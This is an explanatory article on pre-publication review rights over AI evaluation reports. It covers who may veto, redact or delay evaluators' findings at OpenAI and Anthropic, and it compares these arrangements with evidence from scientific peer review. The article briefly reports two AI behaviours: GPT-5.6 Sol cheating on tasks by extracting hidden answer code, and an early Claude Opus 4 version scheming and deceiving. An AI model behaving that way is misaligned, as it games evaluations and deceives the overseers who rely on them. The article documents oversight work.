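# Pre-publication review rights in AI evaluations and reports

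## What a pre-publication review right is

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote a report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to read and approve the text before METR could publish it, which METR disclosed in a note above the findings (METR, 2026).

OpenAI held a pre-publication review right, which is an agreed power for someone other than the author to see a text before release and act on it. Such rights are common outside AI. Journal referees read manuscripts before publication, public bodies comment on an auditor's draft findings about them, and drug companies often read the papers from trials they fund. In AI the rights matter because a few companies hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. An outsider who wants to see that evidence usually signs a nondisclosure agreement, which tends to let the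 company see whatever the outsider writes before it is published.

A pre-publication review right can help remove mistakes from a text before anyone relies on it, or it can let the reviewer decide what the public gets to read. The effect depends mostly on details that a phrase like "subject to review" leaves out.

### The documents and the organisations

An AI company that releases a major model normally publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies also publish a risk report, an evidence-based argument about how much risk their models pose. Government institutes also test models and publish their evaluations. International scientific reports summarize the state of research for many governments. The main one for AI is the International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An older precedent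 is the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), each of which includes a short Summary for Policymakers that governments approve line by line.

An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests models or reviews claims about them. METR, for example, says it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. Apollo Research looks for signs that models try to subvert the controls their developers place on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helps fund METR, tests the most capable models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, does similar work.

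A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced pilots with four organisations. One of them sends six people into the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). How close the access comes to an employee's is disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from AI safety researchers that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

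### Five settings

Two review rights can go by the same name and have little else in common. To know what a given right amounts to, a reader needs five facts about it:

- who reviews
- which version of the text they see, and what evidence comes with it
- what they may do to the text
- how long they have
- what trace of the review reaches the public

A review from spring 2026 shows all five. Anthropic had published a risk report arguing, among other things, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument, and an appendix describes the terms of the review.

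The reviewers were a small team at METR. The choice of reviewers can indicate the purpose of a review. Engineers who built a system can spot wrong claims about how it works, and lawyers can spot trade secrets. A communications team, such as the one that read the GPT-5.6 Sol report, is an odd choice for catching statistical mistakes.

METR saw the report and a nonpublic supplement, which included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. Reviewers often get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators can often only put questions to a model and read its answers, and that they receive limited technical information, which they often cannot verify.

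When people argue about review rights, they usually mean the third setting, what the reviewer may do. The weakest power is a comment right, which lets the reviewer send objections that the author must consider but may reject. A right to correct facts covers only errors that evidence can settle, but an author will find it harder to refuse. A redaction right lets the reviewer have specified information removed from the public version. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, for instance, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. A right of delay lets the reviewer hold a text back for a time. Without a deadline, it becomes close to the strongest power, an approval right or veto, which lets the reviewer stop a text, or a sentence in it, from being published.

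Anthropic held two of these rights over METR's review. It could redact sensitive information, though METR could tell readers it had done so, and it could veto publication. It used neither right. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This guards against silent withdrawal, which means leaving an assessment before publication without the public learning of it, because people who know about a review can notice if it never appears.

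METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its final versions on 27 April. The process took about seven weeks for one section of one report. Evaluators can get far less time to test a model before release. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate.

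METR published the dates, the powers Anthropic held and a list of changes between its two versions. Few reviews leave such a full record. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of the work. Similarly, Apollo Research obtained OpenAI's agreement that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits under which it works in its embedded pilot. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency", and it at least lets readers take those terms into account.

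### Two directions

Outsiders sometimes review a company's text before publication, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, and sometimes a company or government reviews an outsider's text, as OpenAI did with METR's. When an outsider has a right to comment on a system card, the risk is that the company will ignore the comments, whereas a company with a veto over an outsider's report can block its publication.

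The Anthropic case ran in both directions at once. METR was criticising Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could block the criticism. (METR's side of it also came late, since the risk report was already public, so its objections could shape only the revised version.)

| Document | Author | Who reviews before release | Direction | Typical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | AI company | Outside evaluators the company invites | Outsiders review a company's text | Comment |
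| Government evaluation | Government institute | The company that built the model | A company reviews an outsider's text | Depends on the institute's agreement with the company |
| International report | Independent scientists | Other experts and governments | Experts and governments review an outsider's text | Comment; approval for the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers |

In practice, the rows can overlap. System cards often summarize outside evaluators' findings, so a company may be reviewing an evaluator's full report while writing its own summary, the only account of the findings that most people will read.

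### The case for accuracy

The party under review usually knows things the author does not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, gives several examples. METR had meant to raise a significant objection about whether the training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks. The scan had failed to run on 4% of them, but staff had made a basic check of the ones it missed, and METR downgraded its objection to a minor one. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research.

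Anthropic also told METR that one of its own experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model probably performs worse at the task than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

Experts who review a company's text also catch mistakes. The risk report's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the report, none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly that it could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first answered otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate statement was that 15 participants had said no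 and one had not answered. Anthropic was expected to correct the report. The error was small, but it affected the main evidence for the claim, and an outsider without the nonpublic material would have had little chance of finding it.

In a methodology review, outsiders critique how a company ran its own tests without repeating them, so they can sometimes improve a test they could not run themselves. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it retrained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outside organisations have the equipment for that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors instead spent several weeks critiquing the method, which OpenAI changed in response. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. A comment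 right is weaker without such a record, because the company can advertise that experts reviewed its work without disclosing what they said.

Companies also want to review outsiders' reports for a reason that has more to do with access than accuracy. They won't share secrets without some assurance that the secrets won't be published. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* suggests how much this work depends on companies' cooperation. Twelve of the fifteen entries are labeled "Partnership". The three without company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

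### The case for capture

The reviewer who knows the facts best also has the most at stake in the wording. A review right can therefore lead quietly to capture, in which a body meant to check an interest comes to serve it, even if nobody falsifies anything.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report shows how much room there is. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the time horizon came out at about 11 hours. If it counted the cheating as success, the figure passed 270 hours. Throwing out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range running from 13 to 11,400. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. A reviewer with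 a veto could have pressed for any one of them as the headline and defended the choice with a respectable argument. (A company might well prefer the high number for its customers and the low one for its regulators.)

There is no sign that OpenAI did this. METR reports an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality, and says it changed no conclusions and softened no language as a result. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Either side could abandon the informal understanding, and only a report that OpenAI badly wanted to stop would test it. The GPT-5.6 Sol report was not such a test, because METR concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

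Pressure can also affect a report before the reviewer reads it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even when payment does not depend on results, an auditor may suspect that future work or continued access does. That auditor has a reason to soften the draft in advance, and the reviewer can then truthfully say that it asked for no changes.

Their own proposal tries to keep the benefits of review while limiting companies' control, in effect by letting them comment but not veto. Companies would get set occasions to correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document the responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers could see the company's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Any remaining disputes would go to something like arbitration,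 without holding up the audit for long.

### What would count as evidence

The errors a review catches are the most direct evidence that it improves accuracy, provided an outsider can confirm that they were errors. Readers can check the miscounted survey answer reasonably well, because METR printed both the original claim and the corrected one. The downgraded objections in the sabotage review are harder to judge. METR honestly labelled the objection it dropped as resolved by private correspondence, but readers cannot see that correspondence. They therefore cannot easily tell whether an author was persuaded by a good fact or worn down by a persistent company.

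Changed conclusions are ambiguous for the same reason. A change is evidence of improved accuracy only when a new fact comes with it. In the risk report case, the review corrected an error and exposed a weak argument, but the conclusion did not change. METR found the published evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record in public use.

Suppressed findings would be the strongest evidence of capture, but they are the hardest to observe because a successful veto keeps them out of print. METR's first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 took place entirely under nondisclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. If it had found something alarming, the public might never have known. The absence of known suppressed findings is therefore weak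 reassurance, and comparing drafts with published texts, where possible, provides better evidence. METR made part of that comparison possible in the Anthropic case by releasing its original and updated reviews together in May, when it recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026).

Delay would point to control if unflattering reports waited longer than flattering ones, but a slow review can also be better informed. By the time METR's review of the risk report came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any risky field of science, and METR relied heavily on that fact. Such evidence becomes available only after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

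## Who reviews what between AI companies and outside evaluators

AI companies and outside evaluators usually set review rights in private contracts. The public learns the terms from announcements, from notes that evaluators attach to their reports and, in OpenAI's case, partly from a questionnaire. The terms have changed a great deal since 2023, when METR had no right to publish its findings. Since October 2026, Anthropic has had no veto over reports by the METR team working in its offices.

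### The 2023 pilots

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, test early versions of the model. The team ran a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude. In December 2023, it became a separate organisation called METR.

The evaluators worked under nondisclosure agreements. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody formally expected the results to inform the release decision.

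*Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, published by the Alignment Research Center in March 2023, described both evaluations, but the team had no right to publish without the companies' agreement. OpenAI's system card also described the GPT-4 pilot and listed its limits. The evaluators could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for a particular task, and they never had the version that OpenAI released. That version had improvements, such as a longer context length, that were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. METR has since asked people not to say that it audited either model.

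### OpenAI's approval clause

By August 2025 METR could write its own public report on GPT-5, but OpenAI had to review and approve it. OpenAI had some passages removed. Sato, restating the report's "Note on independence", wrote that "none of the redactions had any effect on our conclusions". METR had also given OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the model's release, which left OpenAI a little time to act on the findings or object to them.

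In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with evaluators who test models before release. Under these terms, an evaluator may publish its results as research if the use is not commercial, if it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and if it first submits the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing".

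Even if an evaluator removed all confidential information from a report, it would still need OpenAI's approval to publish. The excerpts list no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse and set no deadline for its answer. OpenAI says it reviews publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy, while the informal understanding behind the GPT-5.6 Sol report covered only confidentiality. The difference matters because a company that checks facts can also dispute how an evaluator scored a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on the scoring.

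OpenAI also defines confidential information broadly enough to cover its unreleased models and everything they produce, including the evaluator's results from testing them. A model counts as unreleased if it has not been released when the evaluator wants to publish, so results become easier to publish after release. But the definition also applies to individual versions and snapshots. Evaluators who test before release often get early snapshots that the company may never release, so their results may stay confidential even after the model is out.

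Under these terms, if the tests went so badly that OpenAI shelved a model, the results would remain confidential, even though the public would have the most reason to want them. One excerpt lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator who signed it would need permission even to describe them.

### The final say over a system card

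The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices, asked companies in 2025 what they let outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's answers, from July, cover both evaluators' reports and its own system cards.

Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release, but anyone who runs their own tests on the released model may publish without asking. This limits the veto, because an evaluator whose report OpenAI blocked could repeat the work on the public product, though without the special access it had before release. For its model o3, OpenAI reported giving outside evaluators versions without the usual safety filters and versions trained to answer any request, neither of which the public can get.

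A system card may include agreed excerpts from an evaluator's report, but OpenAI keeps "the final say" over what goes in. In some cases OpenAI writes its own summary of the evaluator's findings and shows it to the evaluator before release, which gives the evaluator at most a right to comment. An evaluator who thought the summary misleading could try to publish a fuller account, but would also need OpenAI's approval if that account drew on pre-release testing. OpenAI therefore controls both accounts, at least until the evaluator can work from the public model.

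Two other companies' answers appear beside OpenAI's. The American company xAI reported that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked several generous options, including a commitment to reproduce an independent report in its model card without redactions, but it declined to name any evaluator, so outsiders cannot check whether such a report exists.

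### An adverse finding that a company printed

A company with the final say can still publish unfavorable findings. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's assessment of an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at such high rates when deception would help it that Apollo advised against deploying it internally or externally. Anthropic published this advice and said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem.

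Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the evaluator's advice, since it could presumably have described the result in much milder terms. But the advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not sell, and the company already had a response. Publishing an evaluator's advice against the model that customers were about to use would be far more damaging. Readers also can't tell from one published warning how many others companies have left out.

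Evaluators can make omissions easier to spot by publishing their own records. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its system-card assessments, what it tested and its key findings. The July 2026 entry for GPT-5.6 Sol covers strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Readers can compare each entry with the company's version, although OpenAI's approval clause would presumably apply to both.

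### Reviews and pilots before the embedded evaluators

Going by the list in METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed all or part of an Anthropic risk report five times between October 2025 and November 2026. (It also took part in OpenAI's gpt-oss review.)

Anthropic was fairly generous with evidence. For the 2025 report, it gave METR the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, interviews with key employees, and written answers to questions. For the February 2026 report, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

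*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, mostly to wording, and changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers had less information this time because they worked only from the internal version of the risk report. They published the review on 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced better terms, but they had taken on the job before the announcement.

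METR divided these powers differently in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public evidence could appear in the public report. According to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control". However, a company could withdraw silently before publication.

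Letting a company control which evidence is published, but not what the evaluator concludes from it, seems better than OpenAI's general approval clause. The company can still protect its secrets. However, a conclusion may then be published with little of its supporting evidence, and readers must decide how far to trust the evaluator.

### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It said evaluators could see that material on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions.

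Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within narrow categories of sensitive information set in advance in the agreement, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

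Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, covered the arrangement for the French technology site Clubic under a headline stating that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is correct in that Anthropic has no veto, but it is less clearly correct about redactions, because EconoTimes reported that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. METR can object publicly, but only without revealing what the passage contained, which makes the objection hard for others to judge.

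The first reports under the new access came out on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR described the redaction right in broader terms, writing that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in the text. That is hard to reconcile with narrow categories. Perhaps the categories are broad enough to cover most of what an evaluator learns inside the company, or perhaps METR was summarizing loosely. Either way, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

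METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing under the older terms.

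These terms apply to METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so a reader who sees "independent evaluators" in an Anthropic document can't assume the company had no veto without knowing which evaluator it was.

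### OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication. This is weaker than a right to delay publication, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may treat the request as binding.

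Apollo has given the most detail about its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

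Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish anything that rests on its staff's conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. There is a decent argument that this improves accuracy, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the claim. But the rule also gives OpenAI a way to keep an embarrassing remark out of print. Apollo limits that power by reserving the right to say that OpenAI declined to attest and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo had heard something it could not confirm, which is much more than readers of the 2023 system card could know.

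The other agreements differ mainly in what the evaluators can see and whom they write for. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and records from training and monitoring. METR has also preliminarily agreed to a further test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still be useful, but a public check on OpenAI requires reports written for the public.

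Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but shares the complaint that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The METR team at Anthropic has wider access on paper. The two arrangements differ less on publication, since both companies can remove confidential evidence, and METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can each tell readers how much that evidence mattered.

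Neither programme clearly provides everything that evaluators and researchers had asked for. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear mechanisms for escalating concerns. Apollo's pilot, by contrast, lasts four months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A right to publish addresses only part of this problem, because a company can let an evaluator publish everything without acting on the findings.

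### METR's own conditions

METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement. As METR applied it in November, the approach gives METR the right to tell readers whether the company redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

These modest conditions assume that a company will redact and ensure that readers find out. METR had worked in much the same way before. In its report on the four-company pilot, it stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Making disclosure a firm condition is better than relying on habit, because a company that wants METR's name on an assessment has to agree to disclosure before it knows what METR will find.

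METR decides what counts as significant, and readers have to take its word. Its independence therefore matters more when more is redacted. In its description of itself, METR says its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it could not remove.

### The terms side by side

| Arrangement | Company's power over the text | What the evaluator may tell readers | Source of the terms |
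|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Complete, since the evaluators had no right to disclose findings | Nothing without the company's agreement | METR's account; OpenAI's system card for the limits on access |
| OpenAI's testing before release, including METR's GPT-5 report, 2025 | Approval right and redaction right | METR disclosed the review and the redactions | Contract excerpts from OpenAI; METR's note |
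| Evaluators' findings in OpenAI's system cards, 2025 | Final say over content | Comments to OpenAI on the summary before release | OpenAI's survey answers |
| METR's pilot with four companies, 2026 | Approval of non-public evidence; silent withdrawal | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions | METR's account |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto and redaction of any part | That Anthropic held these powers and made no redactions | METR's note |
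| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redaction right, no veto | Whether Anthropic redacted, whether it mattered and whether it was justified | Anthropic's announcement; METR's notes |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, from October 2026 | More control than over METR | Less than METR may | Anthropic's announcement |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | May request redactions and delay | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions | Announcements by both parties |
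| METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Redaction right; may request delay | Their own findings, within the agreed scope | Mainly OpenAI's announcement |

OpenAI's excerpts are the only contract language behind this table, and they omit much of the contracts. For METR's work inside Anthropic and Apollo's inside OpenAI, both parties have publicly described the terms, so readers can at least compare their accounts. Only Anthropic has summarized its terms with its other evaluators, and only METR has summarized those of the four-company pilot. Even a detailed summary can omit the most important term. For example, Apollo wrote that OpenAI "may request redactions", which leaves unclear whether Apollo can refuse.

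## Expert review before release and the errors it catches

Review makes a text more accurate only if the reviewers find its mistakes and the author fixes them. Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported. AI companies do not seem to have published a similar test, so the best evidence on AI documents comes from a few reviews that METR has described in detail.

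### Planted errors

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who replied caught about a third of the major errors. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of them, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Of the reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

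For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found.

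In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and trained some of the reviewers during the trial. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only small effects.

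A single reviewer catches perhaps three major errors in ten, but journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting each error, together they would catch about 66% of errors. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In the 2008 trial, the error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error in it, so a second or third reviewer would often have found the same error again.

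These experiments may be a little unfair to reviewers, because someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven when the editor only needs to know whether to publish. But the planted errors were also easier to find than many real ones, since the experimenters had to choose errors that a careful reader could find on the page, and many real errors are in data or code that a journal reviewer never sees.

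### Whether the text gets better

Goodman, Berlin and colleagues (1994) tested the second step in *Manuscript Quality before and after Peer Review and Editing at Annals of Internal Medicine*. Forty-four experts, who did not know the study's purpose, scored versions of 111 accepted papers from before and after review on 34 aspects of reporting. Scores rose on 33 of the 34, but the average gain was only 0.23 points, from 3.5 on a five-point scale. The biggest improvements were in how authors discussed limitations, generalised from their results, used confidence intervals and worded the tone of their conclusions. The weaker half of the manuscripts gained two to three times as much as the stronger half.

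The study had no control group, and the journal's editors did some of the work, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to reviewers. Comparisons of preprints with published papers have the same problem, but they also find small gains. *Comparing Quality of Reporting between Preprints and Peer-Reviewed Articles in the Biomedical Literature* (Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues, 2020) checked whether papers reported the details readers need. The share of those details reported was 4.7 percentage points higher in the published versions than in the preprints of the same papers. *Tracking Changes between Preprint Posting and Journal Publication during a Pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined abstracts from the first months of COVID-19. Conclusions changed in 17% of the COVID-19 papers and 7% of the others, but most of those changes did not alter the basic message.

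*Editorial Peer Review for Improving the Quality of Reports of Biomedical Studies* (Jefferson, Rudin and colleagues, 2007), a systematic review of 28 studies for the Cochrane Collaboration, found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of research. Jefferson and colleagues warned that peer review is hard to study and that a lack of evidence for a benefit does not show that there is none. Two of the studies suggested that the editorial process makes papers more readable and better reported.

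Review seems to improve a typical paper modestly, mostly by making it clearer and more cautious. More caution would be useful in an AI risk report, because the company has an obvious reason to sound confident. But these improvements don't establish whether the underlying results are right.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers can also be wrong about whether a text is good enough to publish. In 2014 the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on whether to accept a quarter of them. Since each committee accepted under a quarter of the papers, one committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. That figure would have been about 77% if the committees had chosen at random, so they did better than chance.

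The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review process. This is a reason to be cautious about giving outside experts a veto over AI documents, because one panel might block a report that an equally qualified panel would have passed. Inconsistency between reviewers matters less for comments, because an author can use a good point even if only one reviewer makes it.

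AI may be able to help reviewers. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025. A language model read draft reviews and sent private suggestions to reviewers whose comments were vague, mistaken about the paper or rude. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% updated their reviews, taking up over 12,000 suggestions. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer replies to each other afterwards. The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors or whether the papers became more accurate. Models are much better now, and a repeat might well find larger effects.

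### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a finished experiment can usually get the author to admit it, but seldom to rerun the experiment. Registered Reports are a type of journal article designed to catch such flaws before data collection. Authors first submit their question, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal then promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.

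*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap probably arises because many Registered Reports try to replicate doubtful findings. Even so, it is hard to believe that researchers are right 96% of the time. Registered Reports remove two causes of such a high rate, because journals can't reject a paper for a dull result and authors can't quietly switch to a better-looking analysis.

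In *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to judge Registered Reports against similar ordinary papers. On a scale from −4 to 4, where zero meant no difference, the researchers rated Registered Reports about one point better for the rigour of their methods and analysis, with no clear loss of novelty or creativity. Scientists choose whether to use the format, so those who do may be more careful to begin with. But the effect is much larger than any from reviewing finished manuscripts.

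### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

The closest AI equivalent is METR's 2025 review of how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. METR read the plan early enough to affect the experiments. OpenAI sent METR a draft of its paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. METR and other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting.

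The review's scope was narrow. According to METR, OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it proposed additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. The experiments covered biological and chemical weapons and hacking, two of the three risk categories in OpenAI's framework. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or what an attacker with more funding than OpenAI had assumed could do with it.

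METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

- **Check ProtocolQA more thoroughly.** This test asks models about laboratory protocols. It mattered because OpenAI's o3, which was already close to the High level, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.
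- **Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA.** OpenAI added a set of protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors.
- **Show how scores change when the model gets more computing power to answer.** METR wanted these plots for the biology and hacking tests. OpenAI published them for one test.
- **State what the imagined attacker has.** OpenAI's paper set out its assumptions about the attacker.
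- **Report how often the model refused, before and after the hostile training.** Otherwise a low score could mean that the model would not help, when the question was whether it could. OpenAI published several graphs for a version trained only to stop refusing, and explained the training.
- **Give clear criteria for High capability, and justify them.** OpenAI explained why ProtocolQA was useful, but published no criteria.

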